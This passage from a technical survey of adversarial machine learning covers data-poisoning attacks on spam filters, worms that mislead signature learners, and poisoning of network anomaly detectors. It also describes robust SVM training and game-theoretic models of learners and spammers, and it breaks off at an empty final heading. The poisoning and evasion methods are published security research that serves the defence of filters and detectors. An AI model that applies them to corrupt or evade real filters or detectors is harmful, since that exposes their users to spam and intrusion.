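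For the focused attack, they used 5,000 messages and chose 20 legitimate messages as targets. The attacker sent 300 messages (6% of the original training mail, though the paper says 16%), each with the headers of a real spam message. When the attacker guessed 30% of a target's words, the filter's verdict changed for 60% of the targets. With only 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. These percentages are rough because there were so few targets. A partial guess could work because the scores of the guessed words rose a lot, while the scores of the missed words fell only slightly.

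A follow-up by Nelson and colleagues (2009), *Misleading Learners*, added a third attack, which gets spam into the victim's inbox.

### Rejecting messages that reduce accuracy

Nelson and colleagues tried two defences. The first, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each new message before the filter learns from it. The defender draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages from the existing mail, trains one filter with the new message and one without it, and compares their errors on the test messages. The defender repeats this five times with different samples and rejects the new message if it increases errors too much on average.

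RONI caught every dictionary message in the experiment and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. Each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages that the filter recognised by at least 6.8 on average. No ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4, so any cut-off between the two numbers separates the two groups. A dictionary message contains most of the words in everyone's mail, so it harms whatever messages the defender tests. One bad addition also has a large effect when the training set has only 20 messages.

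Focused attacks got past RONI because they target a message that has not arrived yet. Spam that names three rival bidders barely changes how the filter classifies 50 old emails about other things. A defender could detect the harm only by testing on mail similar to the target, which requires guessing what the attacker wants to block. An attacker might also get past RONI by dividing a dictionary among many short messages that each do little harm. Nelson and colleagues did not test this, and they described their RONI results as preliminary.

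The second defence moves the two thresholds instead of rejecting messages. Poisoning raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so spam may still score higher even when the old thresholds no longer separate the two. The defender trains the filter on half the mail and uses the other half to choose new thresholds. This stopped SpamBayes from classifying any legitimate mail as spam. But even when attack messages made up only 1% of the inbox, the filter marked nearly all spam as "unsure", so users would have to sort it themselves.

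### Whether spammers poisoned filters

Graham-Cumming had reviewed the earlier experiments in 2006 and concluded that poisoning was real, but "either impractical or defeatable". He also tried his own attack, meant to get spam through. His filter measured how typical a word was of spam by the share of spam messages that contained it. He lowered that share by sending spam messages whose whole body was one random string, such as HLAHEJGE. If a word occurs in 10% of spam, ten such messages for every ordinary spam message lower the figure to 0.9%.

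The attack worked, but it took an impractical number of messages. After Graham-Cumming sent 341,700 one-word messages, the filter caught just under 97% of real spam, down from 99.8%. The attack let about 100 spam messages through, or one for every 3,400 one-word messages. Deleting rare words from the filter's database would have stopped the attack.

The SpamBayes experiments support only part of his verdict. A dictionary attack needs few messages, which makes it more practical than anything he had reviewed, but RONI seems to defeat it. A focused attack needs a few hundred messages of ordinary length, and neither of the defences that Nelson and colleagues tried worked well against it.

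In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) said that the new attack was very similar to the one he had studied with Stern and Shepherd, and that he had not seen spammers use it in the four years since. He thought RONI might still be worth adding, and suggested limiting how many tokens the filter learns from each message. Such a limit would remove most of the dictionary attack's advantage.

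It is not surprising that spammers ignored the dictionary attack, since only the attacker has to send the huge messages, but every spammer benefits if users switch off their filters. Mason's observation is weaker evidence about focused attacks, because those would come from someone with a grudge or a contract to win, and the victim might never learn that a message had gone missing. Ten years later, *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) listed spam filters and antivirus engines among the systems that attackers had manipulated in practice with malicious data. It cites a 2013 conference presentation on antivirus engines but gives no source for spam filters.

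### Worms that mislead signature learners

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. A network filter can block it with a signature, a set of byte strings that identifies the worm's traffic. The research system Polygraph learned signatures automatically, and its simplest method was to require every string that all captured samples of the worm had in common. In *Paragraph* (2006), Newsome, Karp and Song showed how a worm could exploit this. The worm at first carries 400 strings it does not need, so the signature requires all 400. The worm then leaves one out, and the signature no longer matches. When Polygraph captures a new sample and corrects the signature, the worm leaves out another. In a simulation with a million vulnerable computers, a worm without the extra strings infected 4,990 (0.5%) before a correct signature stopped it. A worm with them infected 330,000,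 even though the defender distributed every new signature instantly.

Every sample in this attack was real worm traffic with the correct label, so more careful labelling would not have helped. The same is true of an attack on Polygraph's naive Bayes learner that makes some harmless traffic score higher than the worm. Suppose ten strings always occur together in harmless traffic, in 5% of requests. Each copy of the worm carries three of them, chosen at random, so each string occurs in 30% of worm samples. The learner then multiplies the odds of a worm by 6 for each of these strings in a request. A harmless request with all ten scores 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. A copy of the worm scores 6³, or 216, multiplied by the contribution of its essential strings. If those strings occur in one harmless request in 10,000, the worm's score is only about 2 million, so any threshold that catches it also blocks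 5% of harmless requests.

Newsome and colleagues suggested, without testing it on a spam filter, that a spammer could do the same with the vocabulary of job offers. Users would then have to choose between letting spam through and losing mail they badly want. The difficulty extends beyond Polygraph. *Limits of Learning-based Signature* gives lower bounds on how long any learner that extracts byte patterns must take to find a correct signature against an adversary.

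### Shifting a detector's idea of normal traffic

An anomaly detector learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm when something differs too much from it. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues attacked a detector that watches the volume of traffic on every link of a large network. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. The detector treats variation along the four main directions as normal and raises an alarm if there is too much variation outside them. An attacker who plans to flood one route can send irregular amounts of junk traffic along it during the training week, so that PCA counts variation on that route as normal. On data from Abilene, an American research network, the detector missed 4% of attacks after clean training and 24% after the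 attacker had added an average of 10% to the traffic on the links along the route. An attacker who increased the volume by 5% a week could have a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. In *Antidote* (2009), Rubinstein and colleagues proposed an alternative to PCA that is less affected by extreme measurements.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far an attacker can shift a simpler detector, which averages its n training points and accepts anything inside a sphere of radius r around that average, the centroid. The attacker wants the detector to accept a target point outside the sphere. The best strategy is to keep adding points at the edge of the sphere nearest the target, so that the detector accepts each one and the centroid moves toward it. Let D be the distance the centroid has moved, measured in multiples of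 r, and i the number of attack points.

If the detector keeps all its data, each new point counts for less than the one before, and D is at most ln(1 + i/n). If it discards an old point whenever it adds a new one, D grows as i/n. With 1,000 training points, moving the centroid by three radii takes about 19,000 attack points in the first case and 3,000 in the second. Keeping all the data is safer, but the detector then adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes in traffic.

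These figures assume that the attacker sends all the new traffic. If the attacker sends only a share ν, each attack point pushes the centroid forward by r/n, while each harmless point pulls it back by an average of Dr/n. The two balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so on average the centroid never moves further than

D = ν/(1 − ν)

With 5% of the traffic, the attacker can shift the centroid by about 5% of the radius, however long the attack lasts. To shift it by D radii, the attacker needs a fraction ν = D/(1 + D) of the traffic, which has the same form as Kearns and Li's bound. In their proof, too, the attacker's examples have to balance a fraction of the genuine ones.

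The calculation also assumes that the detector keeps learning from all harmless traffic. In practice, the detector rejects some harmless points because they fall outside the sphere as it moves, and these points no longer pull the sphere back. Kloft and Laskov therefore consider a detector that stops learning and returns to a safe state when its false positive rate exceeds a limit. With a limit of 1% and an attacker who sends 5% of the traffic, the maximum average shift is still only about 6% of the radius.

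Without such limits, the attack was easy. Kloft and Laskov trained a detector on 250 real web requests and tried to make it accept exploits from 20 classes, with the attacker controlling all new traffic. Each exploit required at most about 88 attack requests, equal to 35% of the original training data. An operator can enforce a limit on false positives, but the attacker's share of the traffic also depends on how many other people use the server.

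## Support vector machines trained against worst-case changes

Cleaning the training data doesn't prevent evasion. Lowd and Meek could stop padded spam only by retraining after it had arrived, and Dalvi's filter was designed only for the disguise that its model of the spammer predicted. From 2006, several groups trained SVMs to handle altered inputs by choosing the weights that keep the total loss low after the worst permitted change to each training example. This is an early form of what researchers now call adversarial training. *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) defines the term in much the same way, as minimising a risk computed with each sample at its worst-case perturbation.

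In these methods, the adversary's payoff is the learner's loss, so the adversary has no separate aims such as saving effort or selling a product. The methods differ mainly in which changes they permit.

### Deleting the most informative features

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, let the adversary delete up to K features of each example by setting them to zero. The deletions were meant to represent accidental losses as well as attacks. A word such as "hurricane" may identify spam one month and be absent from mail the next, and some of a camera's pixels may fail. A classifier that relies heavily on one such feature performs badly when that feature is missing.

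Multiplying a linear classifier's score by the true label gives a signed score, y(w·x), which is positive when the classifier is right. Feature j contributes ywⱼxⱼ to it, and deleting the feature removes that contribution. The worst deletion therefore removes the K largest contributions. If sᵢ is their sum for example i, the training problem becomes

minimise over w: ½ w·w + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ) + sᵢ)

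(The offset b is the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1 and that the adversary cannot delete.)

Suppose four words of a spam message contribute 1.2, 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4. The signed score is 1.9, so the hinge loss is 0. Deleting the first word leaves 0.7 and a loss of 0.3. Deleting the first two leaves −0.1, which puts the message on the wrong side of the boundary with a loss of 1.1. If ten words contributing 0.23 each replaced the three positive ones, the total would be the same, but deleting two of them would leave 1.44 and no loss. Training on the worst deletion therefore favours classifiers that spread the evidence over many words. The ordinary penalty on w also spreads the weights, but it does not depend on which words occur together in a message.

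The adversary can delete 10 of 57 features in about 43 billion ways, but sorting the contributions finds the worst one without trying them all. The problem also stays convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. For any fixed set of deletions, the loss is an ordinary hinge loss, which is convex in w. The worst-case loss is the maximum of these convex functions, so it is convex too. The oscillation in Dalvi's repeated game cannot arise here, because the learner accounts for the adversary's reply before choosing the weights.

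Standard solvers cannot handle a maximisation inside a minimisation, so Globerson and Roweis used linear programming duality to rewrite sᵢ as a minimum:

sᵢ = minimum over zᵢ and vᵢⱼ of Kzᵢ + Σⱼ vᵢⱼ

subject to zᵢ + vᵢⱼ ≥ yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ and vᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every j

Here zᵢ is a cut-off, and vᵢⱼ is the amount by which a contribution exceeds it. In the example with K = 2, a cut-off of 0.8 gives 2 × 0.8 plus an excess of 0.4 for the first word. The total is 2.0, the same as 1.2 + 0.8. Cut-offs of 1 and 0 give larger totals, 2.2 and 2.3. The solver can now minimise over w, z and v together. Globerson and Roweis call the resulting problem FDROP. It is a quadratic program like the one for an ordinary SVM, but with a variable for every feature of every example. They considered it feasible for about a thousand examples with a thousand features each.

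As in an ordinary SVM, the optimal w is a weighted sum of training points, except that K features' worth of values has been removed from each point. Kernels are hard to use with this method because deleting a feature changes the kernel. Globerson and Roweis also considered an adversary who must delete the same K features from every example. That adversary is weaker, but they found no efficient way to compute its best choice.

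### Results on digits and spam

Globerson and Roweis also tested FDROP on twelve pairs of handwritten digits that were hard for an SVM to separate, such as 4 and 9, using only 50 training images of each digit. They then deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels from each test image. As more pixels were deleted, FDROP's error rose more slowly than the SVM's, and the best value of K increased. Removing the 50 pixels that FDROP's adversary would choose made a 5 look like a 3, and a 9 look like a 7.

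This experiment measures protection against accidental damage better than protection against attacks, because the deletions in the test images were random. Globerson and Roweis also chose K on separate images with the same number of missing pixels, so the defender in effect knew how severe the damage would be.

They ran similar tests, again with 50 training messages, on Spambase and on 5,000 emails from one of their own mailboxes. On Spambase, FDROP made fewer errors than the SVM even when they deleted nothing. On their own emails, FDROP also did better when they deleted up to 20 words. With more deletions, neither classifier did better than always guessing the more common class.

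A chapter by Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis in *Dataset Shift* (Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger test without any deletions. They trained on 4,000 emails from one inbox and tested on 7,500 emails from three others, with a vocabulary of 206,908 words. An SVM classified 77.2% of the test mail correctly, and FDROP with K = 14 classified 86.6% correctly. Different people receive different mail, so some words that were informative in the first inbox were probably rare in the others. Training against deleted words seems to have helped with that too.

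### Shifts, rotations and repeated words

*Convex Learning with Invariances* (Teo, Globerson and colleagues, 2007) showed that the worst-case loss is convex in the weights for any set of transformations, not only deletions, as long as the score is linear in the weights. Training then requires only a procedure that finds the worst transformation of a given example. The designer must limit the set to transformations that don't turn the example into something else. A 6 rotated too far becomes a 9, and although "V1agra" is a plausible disguise for "Viagra", a few more edits turn the word into "diagram".

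The training algorithm alternates between attacking the classifier and retraining it. For each example, it finds the transformation with the highest loss under the current classifier and adds it to a list if that loss is high enough. It then retrains on the list, and repeats both steps until it finds nothing worse. Because the list keeps earlier transformations, retraining on new attacks doesn't make the classifier lose its resistance to earlier ones. A faster version updates the weights after each example, as min-max training of neural networks later did.

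Teo and colleagues used 20 transformations of handwritten digits, including shifts of one or two pixels, rotations by 10 degrees and small changes of scale. With 10 to 50 training images per digit, their SVM was much more accurate than an ordinary one. Adding all the transformed images to the training data also greatly improved accuracy, but the resulting classifier had about twice as many support vectors, which makes it slower to use.

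For spam, the adversary can multiply the counts of up to K words by a factor between a lower and an upper limit. FDROP is the special case in which the limits are 0 and 1. On the same collection of inboxes as in the later chapter, but with different preprocessing, an SVM classified 74.8% of the mail correctly and FDROP 81.7%. Training against an adversary that could rescale the counts of up to ten words by factors between 0.5 and 8 raised accuracy to 83.7%.

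With the wider range, the adversary in the four-word example gains more by repeating the good word than by weakening a spam word. Halving the strongest spam word lowers the signed score by 0.6, while repeating the good word eight times changes its contribution from −0.4 to −3.2 and lowers the score by 2.8. The model thus covers a spammer who repeats good words already in the message, but not good word attacks that add new ones, because multiplying a count of zero by eight still gives zero.

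### Regularisation as a shared budget of change

An ordinary SVM turns out to solve a worst-case problem already. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, considered an adversary who can move the training points in any direction but has a single budget c for all of them together. They proved that if no hyperplane separates the two classes, the problem

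minimise over w and b: the maximum, over all changes with Σᵢ|δᵢ| ≤ c, of Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ − δᵢ) + b))

has the same solutions as

minimise over w and b: c|w| + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

The second problem contains only the hinge loss and a penalty on the length of w, with no adversary. The standard SVM penalises the square of that length, but this only changes the scale of the trade-off. A large budget c corresponds to a small C.

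The proof compares the two expressions for a fixed w and b. Moving a point by a distance |δ| changes its score by at most |w||δ|, so a total budget of c can add at most c|w| to the loss. The adversary can always reach this maximum because the classes aren't separable, which means at least one point lies on the wrong side of the boundary. Moving that point a distance c directly away from the boundary adds exactly c|w| to the loss.

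Suppose w has length 2 and three training points have signed scores of 3, 0.4 and −0.2. Their hinge losses are 0, 0.6 and 1.2, which total 1.8. With a budget of 0.5, the adversary can lower one score by 1. Moving the first point adds no loss, because its new score of 2 is still beyond the margin. Moving the third raises the total loss to 2.8, the original loss plus c|w|. If all three points had scored 3, the adversary could not have caused any loss, which is why the theorem requires classes that overlap.

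The theorem gives a reason other than limiting complexity for why regularisation helps on new data. Xu and colleagues treat the test data as a disturbed copy of the training data. As both sets grow, nearly every test point has a training point of the same class close to it, and the penalty limits how much these small differences can increase the loss. They used this argument to prove that, under mild conditions, the SVM's accuracy approaches the best possible as the data grow. Torkamani and Lowd (2014), in *On Robustness and Regularization of Structural Support Vector Machines*, found a similar equivalence for SVMs that predict structured outputs, such as a label for every word of a sentence.

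With a kernel, the same equivalence holds if the adversary moves points in the kernel's larger space. For some kernels, such as the radial basis function, the classes are always separable there, and the penalty gives only an upper limit on the damage. A spammer, however, edits words rather than coordinates in that space. Xu and colleagues stated another theorem connecting the two kinds of change, but Forghani and Sadoghi (2013) published a counterexample in *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"*, which does not affect the result for linear classifiers. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) also has the adversary move points in the larger space, because a simple formula gives the worst-case loss there, whereas finding the worst change to the input is generally intractable.

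### A separate budget for each example

Spammers don't share a budget. Each can edit their own message, whatever the others do. If the adversary can move every point by up to ε, the problem becomes

minimise over w and b: Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + ε|w|)

The adversary moves each point straight towards the boundary, or further past it if the point is already on the wrong side. This lowers the signed score by ε|w|, so the length of w appears inside the hinge loss. *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) derives the worst change for the hinge loss under any way of measuring distance.

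In the example with three points, giving each point a separate budget of ε = 0.5 lowers every score by 1. The losses become 0, 1.6 and 2.2, for a total of 3.8, compared with 2.8 under the shared budget. With thousands of points near the boundary, the difference is much larger. Xu and colleagues considered separate budgets too pessimistic because they allow the worst disturbance to hit many examples at once. That objection is reasonable if the disturbance is noise, but a campaign of padded spam does affect many messages at once.

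The theorem therefore doesn't show that an ordinary SVM withstands evasion. With 1,000 training messages and a shared budget of 10, the adversary can change each message by only 0.01 on average. The theorem does help explain why Lowd and Meek's attacks needed more words against a filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, although that filter used a different loss function.

With separate budgets, training also has no reason to shorten w for points far beyond the margin, because they add nothing to the loss even after the change. Under a shared budget, the penalty c|w| always applies. Both versions are still in use. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) uses an SVM with separate budgets to analyze present-day adversarial training, and *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) studies a shared budget for models that predict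 numbers instead of classes.

### Free-range and restrained attackers

FDROP's adversary also deletes words from legitimate mail, which no spammer can do. In *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning* (2012), Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues let the adversary move only malicious points and compared two models of how far it can move them.

A free-range attacker can move each feature towards either end of its normal range:

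C_f(minⱼ − xⱼ) ≤ δⱼ ≤ C_f(maxⱼ − xⱼ)

With C_f = 0 there is no attack, and with C_f = 1 the attacker can choose any value in the feature's range. If a feature ranges from 0 to 1 and a message has the value 0.2, a C_f of 0.5 lets the attacker choose any value from 0.1 to 0.6. The worst choice for the classifier depends only on the sign of the feature's weight. If the weight is −2, the attacker raises the value to 0.6, which lowers the score by 0.8.

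A restrained attacker moves each feature towards a target xᵗ, such as the average legitimate message, and covers at most this fraction of the distance:

C_ξ(1 − C_δ|xⱼᵗ − xⱼ| / (|xⱼ| + |xⱼᵗ|))

The assumption is that a malicious input loses more of its value to the attacker the more it changes. C_ξ scales the whole attack, and a larger C_δ restricts large relative changes more strongly. Suppose a feature is 1 in the spam message and 3 in the target. The distance between the two values divided by their sum is 0.5, so with C_ξ = 1 and C_δ = 0.5 the attacker can cover 75% of the distance and raise the feature to 2.5. With C_δ = 1, the attacker can raise it only to 2.

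Both models lead to the same kind of training problem:

minimise over w and b: ½ w·w + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + tᵢ)

Here tᵢ is the most the attacker can lower the score of malicious example i, and it is 0 for legitimate examples. Like sᵢ in FDROP, tᵢ is a maximum of functions that are linear in w, so the problem is convex, and duality turns it into a quadratic program.

### Accuracy as the attack grows stronger

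Zhou and colleagues deliberately tested the classifiers with an attack that matched neither attack model. It moved each malicious test point towards a randomly chosen legitimate one, by a fraction of the distance set by the attack's strength. At strength 0 the point stays where it is, and at strength 1 it becomes a copy of the legitimate point, so no classifier can tell them apart.

They used Spambase and a collection of 350,000 web pages, some of them spam. The table gives percent accuracy for some of their settings. The results for the restrained models come from separate runs, in which the ordinary SVM's results differed by up to about 2 points.

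| Data and classifier | No attack | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, SVM | 88.1 | 80.9 | 74.2 | 68.0 | 58.6 |
| Email, free-range, C_f = 0.1 | 88.2 | 85.2 | 81.7 | 75.7 | 59.3 |
| Email, free-range, C_f = 0.5 | 87.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 | 80.4 | 59.1 |
| Email, free-range, C_f = 0.9 | 82.4 | 82.9 | 81.5 | 80.2 | 59.8 |
| Email, restrained, C_δ = 0.5 | 87.4 | 86.0 | 84.9 | 80.4 | 58.6 |
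| Web pages, SVM | 87.4 | 76.9 | 64.4 | 53.4 | 42.7 |
| Web pages, free-range, C_f = 0.1 | 81.4 | 79.0 | 72.7 | 59.1 | 46.3 |
| Web pages, free-range, C_f = 0.5 | 68.4 | 64.9 | 61.7 | 65.8 | 57.2 |
| Web pages, free-range, C_f = 0.9 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| Web pages, restrained, C_ξ = 0.5 | 85.5 | 83.3 | 77.2 | 64.1 | 45.4 |

On email, preparing for a strong attack by setting C_f = 0.5 in the free-range model lowered accuracy by about 1 point when there was no attack and raised it by 12 points at attack strength 0.7. On web pages, the same setting lowered accuracy by 19 points when there was no attack. With C_f = 0.9, accuracy was 60.6% regardless of the attack, which suggests that the classifier labeled every page as spam and so was impossible to evade but useless as a filter.

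The accuracy lost when there is no attack depends on how much the classes overlap. Zhou and colleagues also generated two artificial data sets, one with well-separated classes and one with many points near the boundary. With C_f = 0.5 and no attack, their method was 99.6% accurate on the first set and 65.4% on the second, while a standard SVM reached 100% and 93.2%. When the classes are close together, the strong attacker assumed in training can move malicious points deep into the legitimate class, and the learner can catch them there only by blocking legitimate inputs too.

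The restrained model offered a better compromise. Zhou and colleagues write that it loses no accuracy on web pages when there is no attack, but this is true only of the mildest settings. Without an attack, an SVM scored 87.1%, while the restrained model scored 87.3% with C_ξ = 0.1, 85.5% with 0.5 and 82.2% with 0.9. Zhou and colleagues recommend a C_f of at most 0.3 for the free-range model, and a C_δ of at most 0.5 or a C_ξ of at least 0.5 for the restrained one.

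### Attacks of a different shape

Training can also protect a classifier against the wrong kind of change. Suppose a linear classifier has weights of 3 and 4. If the attacker can move an input a straight-line distance of at most 1, the score can fall by 5, the length of the weight vector w. If the sizes of the changes to all features can add up to at most 1, the best attack changes only the feature with the larger weight and lowers the score by 4. If the attacker can change every feature by up to 1, the score can fall by 7. Xu and colleagues' theorem covers all three cases, with a different penalty for each: the length of w, its largest absolute weight, or the sum of its absolute weights.

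A spammer who wants to change as few words as possible resembles the second case. The matching penalty is on the largest weight. Large weights also made Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter easy to beat. In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) compared SVMs with different penalties on spam and malicious PDF files, as an attacker with perfect knowledge changed more and more words or keywords. The SVM that penalised the largest weight lost accuracy most slowly, as expected from the theorem. However, it gives nearly all features some weight, which makes it slower and harder to interpret than an SVM with many zero weights. They therefore proposed a penalty that combines the largest weight with the sum of the weights, which kept much of the protection with far fewer nonzero weights.

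Zhou's results show that some mismatch does little harm, but the test attack still moved spam towards legitimate mail, which is roughly the behaviour the restrained model represents. A good-word attack would be a harder test of some settings. With C_δ = 1, which Zhou and colleagues used for the web pages, the restrained attacker cannot add a word that is absent from a spam message but present in the target, because the distance between the two values divided by their sum is 1. The free-range attacker can add any word, but that freedom is also why the model is so pessimistic.

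The designer still has to decide how strong an attack to prepare for. Globerson and his co-authors acknowledge in their *Dataset Shift* chapter that their adversary may be too strong when no features disappear or when there is plenty of training data. They suggest choosing K by cross-validation, which can select K = 0 and so produce an ordinary SVM. This avoids needless loss of accuracy on mail that resembles the validation set, but the designer cannot use it to predict how many words spammers will change next month. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with attacks that experts in the field consider likely, then assuming stronger ones until accuracy begins to fall.

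## Nash and Stackelberg games between a learner and an adversary

The adversary in robust SVM training tries to maximize the learner's loss, so the game is zero-sum, meaning one player gains exactly what the other loses. Real spammers gain nothing from a false positive, and disguising their messages takes effort. Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, therefore gave the learner and the adversary separate objectives. Dalvi and colleagues had already done this but did not compute an equilibrium. Brückner and Scheffer looked for conditions under which the game has exactly one equilibrium, and for ways to compute it.

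### A spammer who counts the cost

Suppose legitimate mail scores −1, spam scores 2, and the filter blocks everything above a threshold. A spammer gains 1 if a message gets through and loses 0.5 for each unit by which he lowers its score. A threshold of 0.5, halfway between the classes, leaves the widest margin, but the spammer loses only 0.75 by lowering his message to that score, for a net gain of 0.25. With a threshold of −0.1, he would lose 1.05 to gain 1, so he leaves the message unchanged. The filter then blocks all the spam and passes all the legitimate mail.

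A designer who uses a zero-sum model can miss this solution. No spammer would move a message by 3 units, because the move would take 1.5 from the spammer's payoff and add only 1. If the model still allows moves of up to 3 units, the worst case puts the spam at −1, the same position as the legitimate mail. No threshold can separate the two, and the designer would conclude that the filter must either block everything or let all the spam through.

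The order of moves matters too. If the designer always puts the threshold halfway between the legitimate mail and the latest spam, the game cycles, as the mailing-list example did. The spammer answers the threshold of 0.5 by moving to 0.5, and the designer lowers it to −0.25. Evading the new threshold would carry a penalty of 1.125, so the spammer goes back to 2. A designer who commits to a threshold of −0.1 avoids this cycle, although −0.1 is not the widest-margin threshold for the spam that then arrives.

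### Moving at the same time

In a static prediction game, the players choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, give the fullest account. The learner chooses the weights w, and the adversary, called the data generator, replaces each training message xᵢ with an altered version zᵢ. The altered messages stand for the mail the filter will face later. The two players solve

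learner: minimise over w: Σᵢ aᵢ ℓ_L(w·zᵢ, yᵢ) + ρ_L · ½|w|²

data generator: minimise over z: Σᵢ bᵢ ℓ_G(w·zᵢ, yᵢ) + ρ_G · (1/n) Σᵢ ½|zᵢ − xᵢ|²

The factors aᵢ and bᵢ determine how much message i matters to each player, and each set of factors sums to 1. A large ρ_G imposes a heavy penalty on the data generator for making changes, and a large ρ_L imposes one on the learner for using large weights.

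The data generator represents everyone who sends mail, including legitimate senders. Its loss ℓ_G grows with the score regardless of the true label, because no sender wants their mail blocked. The players' interests therefore conflict over spam but coincide over legitimate mail. In the equilibria that Brückner and colleagues computed on one provider's mail, with logistic losses for both players, the data generator added about 23 words to the average spam message and deleted 31, but made fewer than two changes to the average legitimate message. The model allowed more changes to legitimate mail, but they would have reduced the data generator's loss very little.

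### Conditions for a unique equilibrium

A game can have several equilibria, and players who cannot coordinate may follow different ones. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, but they collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Likewise, a filter from one equilibrium can perform arbitrarily badly against spam from another. A learner can't agree with spammers on which equilibrium to play, so Brückner and colleagues regard an equilibrium strategy as rational only if the game has exactly one equilibrium.

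At least one equilibrium exists if both losses are convex and smooth (twice continuously differentiable), both penalty terms are strongly convex and smooth, and each player chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set. The equilibrium is unique if three more conditions hold:

- The two losses have the same curvature: ℓ_L″ = ℓ_G″, where the derivatives are taken with respect to the score.
- The penalties are strong enough: ρ_L ρ_G > τ² Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ / (λ_L λ_G).
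- Either aᵢ = bᵢ for every message, or the cost of altering one message does not depend on how the others change.

Here λ_L and λ_G are the smallest curvatures of the two penalty terms before multiplication by ρ_L and ρ_G. The number τ is the largest possible value of ½|ℓ_L′ + ℓ_G′|, where ℓ_L′ and ℓ_G′ are the slopes of the two losses.

Logistic losses satisfy the first condition. For a spam message with score s, the learner's loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ) and the data generator's is log(1 + eˢ). They pull in opposite directions, but their difference is s, which is a straight line and has no curvature. With the penalties above, λ_L is 1, λ_G is 1/n and τ is below 1. If all n messages matter equally, the second condition then holds whenever

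ρ_L ρ_G ≥ 1

With ρ_G = 8, the learner needs a ρ_L of at least 1/8. If the penalty for changing the mail falls to a quarter of that, so that ρ_G = 2, the learner needs at least 1/2. The learner should therefore fit the old examples less closely when the mail can change more.

The 2009 paper also stated a uniqueness theorem, but Kanzow found a flaw in its proof. The proof split a matrix of second derivatives into a sum of two matrices, showed that the eigenvalues of each had positive real parts, and concluded that the same was true of the sum. But the sum of two such matrices can have a negative eigenvalue. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (10, 1) both have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum has the eigenvalues 12 and −8. The conditions above come from the corrected theorem.

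An ordinary SVM does not meet these conditions, because the hinge loss has a corner. The Nash SVM of Brückner and colleagues replaces the hinge loss with a similar loss that curves smoothly near the decision boundary. Features that record only whether a word is present also violate the conditions, since the players must choose from a convex set. The experiments therefore represent each message with continuous coordinates, so the data generator can make changes that would be impossible in a real email.

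### Computing the equilibrium

One of the two algorithms in the 2012 paper measures how much the players could reduce their losses by deviating. For any pair of choices, it computes each player's best reply to the other and takes a weighted sum of the reductions. The sum is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. The algorithm repeatedly moves both players part of the way towards their best replies, with steps small enough to lower the sum. In Dalvi's repeated game, each player moved all the way to a reply, and the game never settled.

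The other algorithm avoids computing full best replies. It takes a trial step in which each player reduces its own objective function, computes the slopes at the trial point, and uses them to update the original choices. Each round takes little computation, but the method often needs several thousand rounds.

Brückner and colleagues started both algorithms from random points on samples of 400 emails. All the runs reached the same equilibrium whenever the condition on ρ_L ρ_G held, and also when the product was as little as a quarter of the required value. When it was an eighth of that value, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria.

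### Committing to a filter first

A spammer who can test messages against a filter does not move at the same time as its designer. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, therefore let the learner commit to the weights and the data generator respond after seeing them. The result is a bilevel problem:

minimise over w: the learner's cost at w and z*(w)

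where z*(w) minimises the data generator's cost for that w

(If the data generator has several equally good replies, the learner prepares for the one that hurts most.) Bilevel problems are NP-hard even when everything in them is linear. Brückner and Scheffer found a case in which the inner problem almost disappears. If the data generator can move messages freely in the feature space and pays for the squared distance, its best reply moves each message along w, because a sideways move costs something without changing the score. So zᵢ = xᵢ + tᵢw, and a single number describes the whole change:

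tᵢ = −(n bᵢ/ρ_G) ℓ_G′(w·xᵢ + tᵢ|w|²)

The learner can now minimise over w and the tᵢ together, with one such equation per message as a constraint. The problem isn't convex in general, so a standard solver may stop at a local optimum.

Suppose |w| = 2, ρ_G = 8 and all messages matter equally. If the data generator's loss is the score itself, its slope is 1 and every score falls by |w|²/ρ_G = 0.5. To incur no hinge loss after the change, a spam message must originally score at least 1.5, and a legitimate one −0.5 or less. The result is an SVM with uneven margins, which researchers had already used for other reasons. If the generator's loss is logistic instead, it gains less from changing a message that already passes the filter. A spam message scoring 2 drops by about 0.41, but a message scoring −2 drops by only 0.06.

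### Tests on later mail

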